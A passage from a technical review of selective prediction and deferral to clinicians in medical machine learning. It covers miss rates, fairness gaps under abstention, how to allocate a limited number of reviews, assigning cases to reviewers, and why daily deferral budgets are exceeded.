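| Mutual information | 0.436 | 33.9% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary confidence | 0.639 | 43.9% | 84.6% |

Of the ten scores in the main comparison, ordinary confidence had both the highest accuracy at 80% coverage and the highest miss rate, so a hospital that chose a score by accuracy would have missed the largest share of the retained critical cases.

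However, the miss rate's denominator also shrinks as coverage falls. At 80% coverage, the class-wise score retained 1,293 of the 1,777 critical test images, and mutual information retained 1,183. Multiplying these counts by the miss rates gives about 390 missed cases for the class-wise score and 401 for mutual information. The gap of 11 is smaller than the margin of error on either count, so the class-wise score may prevent few missed diagnoses at this coverage. Much of its lower miss rate comes from retaining more critical cases that the model labels correctly.

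The ranking also depended on the model. With MC dropout, another way of producing varied runs, the area for the class-wise score rose to 0.419, worse than plain entropy at 0.249. In the original model, mutual information computed only on the choice between critical and non-critical grades matched the class-wise score, with an area of 0.284, although the calculation was sometimes unstable. Most of the gain seems to come from measuring uncertainty about the treatment decision rather than from the class-wise formula.

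### Abstention in intensive care

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested abstention on 25 conditions in intensive-care patients, including kidney failure and coronary artery disease. It paired the patients' electronic records from the public MIMIC-IV database with their chest X-rays. Some models used only one source, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) used both. Each model abstained on the patients whose predictions had the highest entropy.

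The ordinary area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was compared with a selective AUROC, calculated by recomputing the AUROC on the retained patients at each threshold and averaging the results. If abstention removed the patients whom the model ranks badly, the selective AUROC would be higher.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
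| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
| MedFuse, rare positives weighted more in training | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9 |

Selective AUROC was lower for all five standard models, although the figures have a wide spread of about 0.1. Lechuga López and colleagues found that MedFuse's average calibration error was only 2.1 percentage points, but the error was 49 points among patients with the condition and 9 among those without it. In all three combined models, conditions with a larger error among affected patients tended to have a lower selective AUROC. The researchers conclude that miscalibration for the rarer class causes abstention to fail, and that the average calibration error hides this miscalibration.

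The failure is real, but this explanation is doubtful because it relies on an estimate that groups patients by whether they have the condition. By that measure, even a perfectly calibrated model has a large error. In the running example, every predicted probability is correct, but the average for the 100 diseased patients is 0.41, so the calculation gives an error of 59 percentage points for them and 7 for the healthy patients.

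A calibrated model can also lose AUROC when it abstains. In the running example, AUROC is 0.89 on all patients but 0.75 on groups A and B alone, because abstention removes the patients whom the model correctly placed at high risk. When a condition is rare, few patients have a probability above 0.5, so those nearest 0.5 are mostly the ones at highest risk. Deferring these patients may benefit them, but it leaves the model to rank only low-risk cases, which are hard to separate.

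The attempted remedies fit this account. Temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all probabilities more or less extreme, left the selective AUROC at 0.705. Giving more weight to rare positive cases in training raised it to 0.764, even though the average calibration error more than doubled. For individual conditions, the gains were small and rarely statistically significant. The study used one retrospective dataset and did not include reviewers or costs, so it cannot show whether abstention would have raised or lowered clinical cost.

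### Gaps between groups of patients

An average over retained cases can also hide differences between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) first reported that abstention can widen these differences, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. One of their five datasets contained 156,848 chest X-rays, used to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have an effusion but no tube or other device, whose disease may still be undiagnosed.

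Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On the X-rays, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair color, it fell steadily. On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage dropped to half, but accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap widened.

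Abstention can lower accuracy in a group when the model is confidently wrong about many of its members. Suppose a model is wrong about 60 of 100 patients in a group, 40 of them with high confidence, and right about the other 40, 20 of them with high confidence. If it abstains on the low-confidence cases, its accuracy in the group drops from 40% to 33%. Jones and colleagues proved more generally that if confidence is distributed symmetrically and meets a mild condition on its shape, abstention raises accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below.

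They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spreads them over the groups at random. The real models did worse than the hypothetical ones in the worst group. Training with group DRO, which minimizes the loss in whichever group is doing worst, reduced the problem considerably, and accuracy in the worst group then rose consistently as coverage fell. Group DRO requires each training patient's group, which hospitals may not have recorded.

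Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to later research. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, studied it in three general-purpose image models, with one confidence threshold set so that the models answered about 80% of images. On bird photographs, when confidence was measured in the usual way (the gap between the scores of the top two labels), the models answered images from the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. Using only the top label's score cut this difference to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, of everyday objects in different surroundings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points and barely improved coverage in one of the models.

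Sahoo and colleagues also point out that adding random noise to any confidence score makes coverage more equal, because it weakens the link between the score and the group. A fairer score should therefore equalize coverage more than noise does at the same error rate, but for one model on the second dataset it did not. They recommend reporting each group's coverage and error together. A low error rate in a group may only mean that the model gave predictions for few of its members.

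*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) links such gaps to uncertainty that is concentrated in under-represented groups, but the gaps do not appear for every characteristic. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a model that predicts whether students will answer a question correctly abstained on 19–22% of cases for every gender. Its abstention rate differed more by age, at 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones.

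A new training method can improve results for every patient group and still widen the gap between groups. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) tested one such method on hospital patients. Selective AUROC rose from 0.559 to 0.723 in patients aged 18 to 45 and from 0.631 to 0.863 in those over 60, so the gap between them roughly doubled. Results for men and women were nearly equal before and after.

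Lenders and colleagues treat unfairness as a reason to abstain. Their system compares a questionable prediction with the outcomes of similar people from a favored group. It defers predictions that look unfair but confident, and reverses those that look unfair and uncertain. This reduces group differences among retained cases, but whether the final decisions are fairer depends on how reviewers decide the deferred cases.

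Hospitals have little evidence on these combined effects. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that studies of abstention usually check only broad groups, which can hide disparities within them. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that existing medical imaging benchmarks do not evaluate fairness, deferral and clinicians' workload together. Minimizing total clinical cost across all patients can still increase one group's share of the harm.

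### The case for accuracy on retained cases

Accuracy on retained cases shows how likely a patient's automatic result is to be right, which clinical cost cannot show. Jones and colleagues define it as the probability that a prediction is correct given that the model was confident enough to make it. Calculating it requires no cost ratio or review cost, so people who disagree about those can still agree on the accuracy. The endoscopy study warns only against comparing it directly with accuracy on all patients, since the retained cases are easier.

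But patients also know which answer they received, and a single accuracy figure combines the two answers. When clinicians review only group C, 26 of the 850 patients labelled "healthy" (3.1%) are diseased. Reviewing group D as well raises accuracy from 95.3% to 96.9%, but a "healthy" result is no more reliable because 26 of those 850 patients are still diseased. If clinicians review 50 patients from group B instead, 22 of 800 (2.8%) are diseased, so a "healthy" result is more reliable under the policy with the lower accuracy.

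Separate error rates for "healthy" and "diseased" results are therefore more useful to a patient than a single combined rate. Where a model does worse in some groups, the rates should also come from similar patients. Someone with an undrained effusion learns little from an error rate based mainly on X-rays of people who already have a chest tube.

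## How should a limited number of reviews be spent?

The two-threshold rule sends 350 of the 1,000 patients in the running example to a clinician. A clinic with time for only 100 reviews has to choose which of those patients to review, and the best choice depends on the expected saving from each review.

### Ranking patients by expected saving

Suppose the clinic has one reviewer, or several interchangeable ones, with room for at most *k* cases, and each case takes one slot. For patient *i*, let $A_i$ be the expected cost of the automatic decision and $R_i$ the expected cost of a review, including the reviewer's own errors. The expected saving is $\Delta_i = A_i - R_i$. If clinicians review the patients in a set *S*, the expected clinical cost is

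$$\sum_{i \notin S} A_i + \sum_{i \in S} R_i \;=\; \sum_i A_i - \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i$$

The first sum on the right is the cost with no reviews, which is the same for every choice of *S*, so the lowest-cost policy is the one with the largest total saving. Replacing a reviewed patient with an unreviewed one who has a larger saving lowers the cost without using an extra slot. Dropping a reviewed patient with a negative saving also lowers the cost. The lowest-cost policy therefore reviews the *k* patients with the largest positive savings, or every patient with a positive saving if there are fewer than *k*.

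Let $\Delta_{(1)} \ge \Delta_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the savings in order. The lowest cost with room for *k* reviews is

$$L(k) = L(0) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \max(\Delta_{(j)},\, 0)$$

Each additional review slot lowers the cost by no more than the one before it, so the cost curve is convex, falling fastest at the start and then flattening. Yu and colleagues prove the same result and add that the sets of reviewed cases are nested, so a patient who is reviewed when there is room for 100 is also reviewed when there is room for 200.

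In the running example with cost-sensitive labels, a review lowers the cost by 0.42 in group B and 0.10 in group C, as before, but raises it by 0.18 in group D and 0.30 in group A. A clinic with 100 review slots should use all of them on group B, which lowers the total cost from 426 to 384. Using them on group C, where the probabilities are closest to 0.5, would lower it only to 416. The model gives all 250 patients in group B the same probability, so the clinic has to pick its 100 at random or use information that the model lacks.

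The proof assumes that every review takes the same time. If reviews differ in length, the clinic should rank patients by saving per minute. Suppose a review takes ten minutes in group B and two in group C, with the saving per review unchanged. Group C then comes first, because its reviews save 0.05 per minute and group B's save 0.042. The proof also fails if reviewers make more mistakes as they see more patients, because the saving on one patient then depends on how many others they see.

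### Ceilings and quotas

A ceiling lets clinicians review at most *k* cases, while a quota requires them to review exactly *k*. The two have the same cost as long as review would reduce the cost of at least *k* cases.

| Slots | Patients reviewed under a quota | Cost with a ceiling | Cost with a quota | Value of one more slot under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 426 | 426 | 0.42 |
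| 100 | 100 of B | 384 | 384 | 0.42 |
| 250 | all of B | 321 | 321 | 0.10 |
| 350 | B and C | 311 | 311 | 0 |
| 400 | B, C and D | 311 | 320 | 0 |
| 1,000 | everyone | 311 | 500 | 0 |

With a ceiling, the clinic stops at 350 reviews and leaves the other slots empty. With a quota of 400, it must also review group D, which adds 9 to the cost. Raising the quota to 1,000 adds another 180 for group A and brings the total cost to 500.

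Published comparisons often use unstated quotas. An evaluator who tests every method "at a 20% review rate" requires each one to send exactly a fifth of the cases to review, including any whose review costs more than it saves. Yu and colleagues did this in one comparison, and the cost of some methods rose as the review rate increased. The comparison is fair because every method has the same quota, but it overstates the cost to a clinic that could stop reviewing early.

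### The price of one more review

The value of one more review slot, which economists call a shadow price, is the saving on the last case that gets a slot. In a clinic with 100 slots it is 0.42, on top of the 0.5 that the review itself costs, so the clinic should be willing to pay up to 0.92 in total for an extra review. A required coverage of 90% implied the same figure earlier. If a false alarm costs $250, as in the earlier conversion, an ordinary review costs $125 and the clinic could pay up to $230 for an additional one. With 300 slots, the most it should pay is $150. With 350 or more, an extra slot has no value.

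Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that a price of this kind is enough to define the best policy. For any fixed model and any ceiling *b* on the share of cases that humans decide, the policy with the lowest expected loss gives a case to a human when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. With review costs included in the saving Δ, the threshold is

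$$t = \underset{\tau \ge 0}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{\tau\, b + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\Delta - \tau,\, 0)\big]\Big\}$$

The first term is the total price of the available slots, and the second is the saving that remains after subtracting the price of one slot for each reviewed case. In the running example, *b* = 0.1 gives *t* = 0.42 and *b* = 0.4 gives *t* = 0. The threshold is zero whenever the ceiling is too high to limit the number of reviews.

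A fixed threshold on the expected saving from review also lets the clinic decide about each patient on arrival, whereas ranking requires the whole day's list. With a threshold of 0.10, a clinician can review any patient whose expected saving is higher, and the clinic can use the model's prediction for the rest. The number of reviews then matches the budget only on average, so the clinic can exceed it on a busy day.

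The price applies to one slot, while the total loss from a limit is the gap between the constrained and unconstrained costs. For the clinic with 100 slots, that gap is 384 − 311 = 73. Health economists make similar calculations. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* estimates that a shortage of pathology staff reduced the annual net benefit of a precision-medicine test by £808,746. Lack of awareness among the bodies that commission the test reduced it by about £4.9 million, so hiring pathologists would have addressed the smaller of the two problems.

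Decision curve analysis also has a measure for limited resources. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use "realized net benefit" for what a model can achieve when, for instance, an intensive care unit has only three free beds. If reviews are the limited resource, the clinic's realized net benefit is 80.8 per 1,000 patients with 100 slots, compared with 84.5 with 350.

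### Does a learned estimate of error beat plain confidence?

All of this assumes that the clinic knows the expected savings. In practice, it has to estimate how likely each automatic label is to be wrong. The simplest estimate is 1 minus the model's confidence, and the main alternative is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors.

The river-temperature study is a controlled test of the two outside medicine. It set costs of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. The second model combined six kinds of signal, including confidence, disagreement between models and distance from the training data. When one wrong and one correct prediction from the 1,208 test days were compared, it ranked the wrong one as more likely to be an error 88.9% of the time, against 86.9% for confidence, but it cost more overall. The table splits each policy's cost per day into reviews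 and remaining errors.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost of reviews | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 0.5, no review | 0% | 0 | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Older heuristic | 74.8% | 0.748 | 0.496 | 1.244 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Cost-sensitive cutoff, no review | 0% | 0 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| Learned error score | 44.0% | 0.440 | 0.127 | 0.567 |
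| Confidence (Chow's rule) | 31.0% | 0.310 | 0.106 | 0.416 |

The learned score led to more reviews, yet the remaining errors were slightly costlier. Its better ranking did not help because the ranking measure counts every pair of days equally, while the cost depends heavily on a few misses and on where the risk estimates fall relative to the thresholds.

The older heuristic, a hand-built score, shows more clearly that catching most errors does not ensure a low cost. It caught 93.2% of the model's errors, more than any other policy, but cost twice as much as a cost-sensitive cutoff with no review and more than reviewing every day. It compares well only with the original cutoff of 0.5. The reported figures are consistent with 88 errors, of which the heuristic left 6 uncaught, all missed warm days with a cost of 100 each. The share of errors caught does not measure how many reviews were needed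 or how serious the remaining errors are.

A result from one model on one river could be due to chance, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other off-the-shelf models. The learned score had a lower cost than raw confidence on six of them. They then recalibrated confidence separately for "warm" and "safe" labels, using the same data but none of the other signals. Recalibrated confidence also had a lower cost than raw confidence on six models. The learned score's average cost was 0.008 per day higher than that of recalibrated confidence, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the learned score helped, most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from correcting the probabilities rather than from the extra signals. On a model that they had deliberately made overconfident, the learned score cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566.

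When the study sent the same share of days to review under every method, no method was best at every share. A rule trained directly on the weather and river measurements did best at 5–10%, Chow's rule at 15–20%, and another confidence-based rule at 30–50%. A fixed budget therefore did not consistently favor the learned score, even though the clinic then needs only a ranking and no threshold.

The ranking proof also applies to clinics because it is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the subject. The finding that using confidence led to lower costs may not apply there. More than half of the test days were warm, while most diseases are much rarer, so a clinic would have even fewer missed cases for learning an error score. The task was also easy, since a model using only the month was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the main model. The costs were illustrative, and no real expert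 reviewed any cases. Yu and colleagues recommend using confidence when a well-calibrated model is applied to familiar data, and using a learned score only after it has lowered the cost on later data. A clinic can follow that advice at little expense, and should include recalibrated confidence in the comparison.

Recalibration matters even when the number of reviews is fixed. If all errors cost the same and the labels are fixed, changing the probabilities without changing the order of confidence leaves the same patients under review. If errors have different costs, changing the probabilities can change which reviews are expected to save the most. Suppose the model gives group B a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.08 and group C 0.30 instead of 0.40. The order by risk is still right, but group B now appears safe, so all 100 reviews go to group C and the clinical cost rises from 384 to 586.

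### Medical images at a fixed review budget

Most of the evidence from medicine comes from segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as blood vessel or background. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Maganti and Gowda, 2026) compares uncertainty scores by the share of errors among the pixels that would be selected for review using each score, at a fixed review budget. The comparison uses four public collections of images of retinal vessels, skin lesions and bowel polyps.

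They first compared two scores, the model's ordinary confidence and the variation in its output when the image was flipped or rotated (test-time augmentation), in nine combinations of dataset and model. In four of the nine, the score that ranked errors better overall caught fewer of them at a 20% review budget. As in the river study, an overall ranking measure was therefore an unreliable guide to which score was better for a particular budget.

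Here, a second model trained to predict errors caught more of them than the original score did in 16 of 18 comparisons at a 20% review budget. The gains were largest where the original score was weak. For one polyp model, the share of errors caught rose from 58% to 87%. Together with the river study, this suggests that a learned score is worth trying when confidence performs badly but will probably add little otherwise. On one retinal collection, the second model learned from only four images, so its results there may not hold for patients with different anatomy.

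The unit of review mattered even more, so a budget of "20%" is unclear unless the evaluator states the unit. On that same collection, switching between pixels, blocks and connected regions changed which score performed best in 62.9% of the settings tested. In one polyp model, the same score caught 46% of errors when reviewers received fixed square blocks and 80% when they received the highest-scoring patches.

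The unit also determines how much work a review budget represents. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) reports that deferring 25% of pixels cut the error rate on accepted pixels by about 80%. But if the deferred pixels are spread over every image, a clinician still has to open every image, and the time saved could be far less than 75%.

The same paper found that test-time augmentation ranked errors much better than dropout, which reruns the model with random parts switched off (0.881 against 0.722). But it applied dropout only near the model's output, and Maganti and Gowda later found that this understates how well dropout works. With dropout in several layers and equal computation for both methods, the scores on the same retinal collection were 0.858 for test-time augmentation and 0.839 for dropout.

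Neither paper tested human reviewers. Both assume that a reviewer corrects every error they receive, which is doubtful near vessel edges. Two human observers disagreed on 5.3% of the retinal pixels, mostly within two pixels of a boundary, so a reviewer there may only replace one defensible label with another. Every score was close to chance on the pixels where the observers disagreed. Both papers' main results also give a missed vessel and a falsely marked one equal weight.

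### Assigning cases to a team

Reviewers usually differ in skill and have separate limits, so a single ranked list is no longer enough. The best reviewer for one patient depends on which other patients need that reviewer. Suppose two radiologists have one free slot each and two patients need a reading. The first radiologist would be right about patient 1 with probability 0.95 and about patient 2 with probability 0.90. For the second radiologist, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.50. Assigning patient 1 to the first radiologist and patient 2 to the second gives an expected total of 1.45 correct readings, while the opposite assignment gives 1.80.

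Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system called DeCCaF for this problem. It has three components:

- A classifier estimates the probability that each automatic label is right.
- A human expertise model estimates the probability that a given expert would be right about a given case. It learns from records in which only one expert judged each case, which is how most workplaces keep them.
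- An assigner chooses who decides each case in a batch, such as one day's work.

Let $q_{ia}$ be the estimated probability that option *a* is right about case *i*, where the options are the two automatic labels and the individual experts. Let $z_{ia}$ be 1 if the assigner chooses option *a* for case *i* and 0 otherwise, and let $H_a$ be the number of cases for expert *a*. The assigner solves

$$\max_{z}\; \sum_i \sum_a q_{ia}\, z_{ia} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_{ia} = H_a \text{ for each expert}, \qquad \sum_a z_{ia} = 1 \text{ for each case}$$

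(The paper prints "arg min", but its text describes a maximum.) The first condition uses an equals sign, so each expert must receive exactly the set number of cases. Alves and colleagues note that an inequality would make that number an upper limit instead. These numbers are used only at this stage, so a manager can change them when somebody is on leave without retraining either model.

DeCCaF gives costlier errors more weight when it trains the two models. The assigner then adds up the resulting probabilities as if every case mattered equally. This picks the right option for a single case but can send the wrong cases to review when slots are limited. In the running example, with a reviewer who is always right, the weighted probability that the automatic label is correct is 0.63 in group B, 0.83 in A, 0.93 in C and 0.98 in D. The assigner would therefore review group A before group C, and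 with 350 slots the clinical cost would be 351 instead of 311. Adding up expected costs instead of probabilities would avoid this.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts. A screening model raised alerts, which nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared about equally. In the six scenarios, missing a fraud was about 3.5, 17.5 or 88 times as costly as rejecting an honest customer. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, which is roughly its advantage over the strongest alternative. That method gave each case to the highest-scoring expert until that expert was full, then moved to the next. DeCCaF was significantly better than this method in five scenarios. In the sixth, which had a cost ratio of 88, the result was inconclusive, and the expertise model did no better than chance at ranking how likely the analysts were to be right.

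These costs exclude the analysts' time. In one scenario with a ratio of 17.5, errors cost the equivalent of 4.58 missed frauds per 100 alerts with the classifier alone and 3.40 with DeCCaF. The difference equals about 21 false alarms, but analysts had to handle about 90 of the 100 alerts to achieve it. Each of their decisions therefore saved the equivalent of about 0.23 false alarms on average, less than the review cost of 0.5 in the running example. With ceilings instead of quotas, the assigner could have kept only the most valuable reviews.

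Alves and colleagues also warn that such a system may give its best experts the hardest cases, which would make their records look worse than other experts'. They suggest sending each expert some cases at random, both to compare experts fairly and to collect new training data. This amounts to a small quota whose added clinical cost can be calculated. In the running example, 20 random reviews in group A would add 6 to the clinical cost.

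### Prices for individual reviewers and budgets for training

For teams of reviewers, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) proved in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the best assignment sets a fixed amount for each reviewer, subtracts it from that reviewer's expected accuracy on each case, and sends the case to the reviewer with the highest result. In the example of the two radiologists, subtracting 0.2 from the first radiologist's expected accuracy is enough to produce the better assignment. Patient 1 then goes to the second radiologist (0.90 against 0.75) and patient 2 to the first (0.70 against 0.50).

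Wu and colleagues also learn the prices and the reviewers' skills while the system is running. A reviewer's price rises with each case received and falls as cases go elsewhere. In one test, two classifiers trained at different hospitals divided up medical images from a third hospital. Assigning images by their features led to fewer errors than random assignment for every split of the work tested. When each classifier took half the images, assigning by features gave an error rate of about 23%, compared with an optimistic 16% for a method that already knew both classifiers' strengths and had no workload limits.

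The main obstacle for clinics is that this method needs the true answer soon after each decision, while a biopsy result or a missed cancer may take weeks or years to appear. Wu and colleagues also count all errors equally, and their limits are long-run target shares, which don't cap a reviewer's work on any given day. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), a method by Nguyen and colleagues sets workload limits earlier, during training, and can learn from records in which some experts' opinions are missing.

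*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) uses "budget" in a different sense. The budget limits how often developers consult experts while training the deferral rule, but not how many reviews take place once the system is in use. Standard training consults every expert on every example, which in a hospital could mean having every radiologist read every training image. DeSalvo and colleagues instead pick one expert at random for each example and consult that expert only if the deferral rules still under consideration disagree enough about the expert's value.

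On ten public datasets, the method reached similar accuracy with less than 40% of the usual number of consultations. The reduction was greater for larger teams, since each example goes to one expert instead of every expert. The simulated experts were unusually easy to tell apart, because each was always right about one class and guessed on the others. Real radiologists' skills overlap much more, so a hospital would probably need more readings to learn who is better at what.

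## Why do deferral budgets get exceeded, and how can that be prevented?

A fixed deferral threshold controls the average number of cases that go to clinicians, but clinicians have to review them day by day. A system can meet its budget over a year and still send too many cases on a single day, to one hospital or to one radiologist. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) cites the case of a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50.

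### Measuring a violation

Let $D_t$ be the number of cases deferred in period *t* and $B_t$ the number of review slots. Over *T* periods, three figures describe how well the two match:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[D_t > B_t] \qquad \text{mean excess} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max(D_t - B_t,\, 0) \qquad \text{mean unused} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max(B_t - D_t,\, 0)$$

Suppose a clinic has 20 slots a day and defers 12, 15, 34, 18 and 21 cases from Monday to Friday. The daily average is 20, so a weekly report would show no problem. But the clinic went over budget on two days, by 15 cases in total, and left 15 slots empty on the other three. Average deferrals minus average slots equals the average excess minus the average number of unused slots, so busy and quiet days cancel out.

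The same figures are needed for each site and each reviewer, because spare review capacity at one hospital does not help an overloaded clinician at another. A system that stops deferring once the review slots are full never exceeds its budget, so its evaluation should also count the patients who qualified for review but received an automatic label instead.

### Chance

Budgets overrun even when nothing about the patients or the model changes. Suppose 200 patients arrive each day, the clinic has 20 review slots, and each patient independently has a probability *q* of deferral. The number of deferrals then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of an overrun is

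$$P(D > 20) = \sum_{k=21}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{200-k}$$

If a clinic sees 200 patients a day and can review 20 of them, a threshold that defers 10% of patients on average will fill the review budget exactly on an average day. The daily number of deferrals varies, however, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 4.2$. A day with 24 deferrals is therefore unremarkable, and the clinic exceeds its budget on 44% of days. A lower target deferral rate makes overruns rarer but leaves more review slots empty.

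| Average deferral rate | Days over budget | Mean excess per day | Mean unused slots per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 9% | 26% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 8% | 12% | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 7% | 4% | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 6% | 1% | 0.02 | 8.0 |

Aiming to defer 7% of cases leaves almost a third of the reviewers' time unused. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to cases that exceed the reviewers' capacity. If clinicians must stay late to review them, the lower target protects them from overtime. If the excess cases keep their automatic labels, the 10% target is often better, since clinicians then complete about 18 reviews a day instead of 14.

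The margin needed also depends on the length of the budget period. With a weekly budget of 100 reviews for 1,000 patients, a target deferral rate of 8.5% keeps overruns to about 4% of weeks, because busy and quiet days partly offset each other. Dividing the work among reviewers makes overruns more likely. If four reviewers each have 5 daily slots for their own 50 patients, a 7% deferral rate puts each reviewer over budget on about 14% of days, and at least one of the four on 44% of days.

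These figures are optimistic because patients do not arrive independently at a constant rate. If the deferral rate is 4% on half the days and 10% on the other half, the average is still 7%, but the clinic exceeds its budget on 22% of days instead of 4%. An influenza season or a weekly specialist clinic could produce this pattern. A hospital should therefore set its margin from its own daily records and use the binomial calculation only as a lower bound.

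### Averages over sites and reviewers

Zhan's glaucoma router deferred 43.7% of the test images overall, but the rate varied widely between the three collections. The last two columns of the table show what would have happened if each collection had come from a separate hospital with enough graders to review 45% of its images.

| Collection | Images | Accuracy of AI alone | Deferral rate | Images deferred | Slots at 45% | Result |
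|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUGE | 400 | 88.2% | 24.5% | 98 | 180 | 82 unused |
| CHAKSU | 336 | 73.2% | 49.1% | 165 | 151 | 14 over |
| ORIGA | 163 | 49.1% | 79.8% | 130 | 73 | 57 over |
| All | 899 | 75.5% | 43.7% | 393 | 404 | 11 unused |

Deferrals stay within the combined budget, but two of the three hospitals exceed their own. Review is most useful on ORIGA, where the classifier was wrong on half the images, so the uneven rates are not a fault in the router. The five earlier methods also deferred the smallest share on REFUGE. A strict 45% limit at each site would return 57 ORIGA images to a classifier that performs badly there. If graders can read images remotely, a hospital group would do better to move reviewing time from the first site to the third.

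Workloads also differed between graders. The busiest of the 12 graders received 97 of the 393 deferred images, while an equal split would have given each about 33. That split was not possible because not every grader had diagnosed every image. One of the earlier methods sent 369 of its 421 deferred images to a single grader. Two penalties that Zhan added during training helped spread the work. Over ten training runs, removing them raised the busiest grader's average share from 37% to 49% and left the clinical cost unchanged.

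### Patients unlike those in the training data

A change in the patients can increase deferrals far more than chance does. In the river-temperature study, Yu and colleagues added a check for unfamiliar inputs, which measures how far each day's weather and river readings lie from the training data. If a day is further away than 95% of training days, the system flags it and raises the estimated probability of error to at least one half. This exceeds both of the study's limits for automatic decisions, so every flagged day goes to review.

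Yu and colleagues then applied the model to ten other river stations without retraining it, and the check flagged 100% of days at all ten. If a check flagged every patient at a clinic with the capacity to review 10% of them, the clinic would receive ten times as many cases as it could handle.

The extra reviews were justified because the classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days at the new stations. Assuming a reviewer who is always right, sending every day to review had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. Chow's rule, which relies on the classifier's confidence, sent only 8% to 36% of days to review and never had the lowest cost. A stable deferral rate at a new site is therefore weak evidence that the model still works, because the model may be confidently wrong.

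Limiting the number of reviews removed most of the protection. When Yu and colleagues forced every policy to review exactly half the days, with a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the daily cost was 1.773 with the check, 1.778 with Chow's rule and 1.865 with no review. The check could detect that the whole site was unfamiliar but gave little help in choosing which days to review. If a check flags nearly every patient in a clinic, reviewing only the top 10% would not make the rest safe, so staff should suspend automatic decisions until they have recalibrated the model on local patients.

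The check also uses some of the budget at a familiar site. On the original river, it flagged 1.2% to 16.6% of days, depending on how strict Yu and colleagues made it. Small calibration errors near the lower threshold, like the one in group A of the running example, can add more reviews.

### Budgets set on probabilities

Developers often apply the budget during training, when the deferral rule still outputs a probability of deferral for each case. Training works better with probabilities because they change smoothly as the rule is adjusted. In use, each case either goes to a reviewer or does not, so the share of cases deferred can differ from the average probability that was held to the budget in training.

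Suppose a system with one reviewer gives each of ten cases a deferral probability of 0.6. The average is 0.6, which satisfies a 60% budget. But if the system then takes the more probable action for each case, it defers all ten. At a probability of 0.4 it would defer none.

With several reviewers, the final deferral rate can instead be lower than the average deferral probability. Zhan's router assigns each case to the AI or to one of the available graders, whichever has the highest probability. If a deferral probability of 0.6 is split equally among three graders, each has 0.2, so the AI keeps the case with 0.4. This may be why the final rate was usually lower, for example 47.7% against an average probability of 51.7%. In a version trained on clinical cost alone, the final rate was slightly higher, at 96.4% against 95.9%.

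A limit that holds on training data can also fail on new cases. Nguyen and colleagues trained a system on microscope images of tissue, aiming to divide the work equally among three experts and the classifier. The experts received 26.5%, 23.1% and 26.4% of the test images, so two of them slightly exceeded their 25% limit.

The simplest remedy for both problems is to choose the final deferral threshold after training, using the yes-or-no decisions on cases held back for this purpose. This corrects the average deferral rate for similar patients, but deferrals can still exceed the budget on some days.

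### Batches and moving thresholds

A clinic can guarantee that it stays within a daily budget by collecting the day's cases, ranking them by expected saving and deferring at most the top *k*. However, no patient can have a final decision until the batch is complete, so Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of ranking impractical for a system in use. Their objection is strong for emergency patients but weak for a screening program that reports results the next morning. Batch ranking also makes a patient's chance of review depend on who else came that day. Hourly batches would shorten the wait, but each would need its own small quota, and slots would go unused when cases are unevenly spread over the day.

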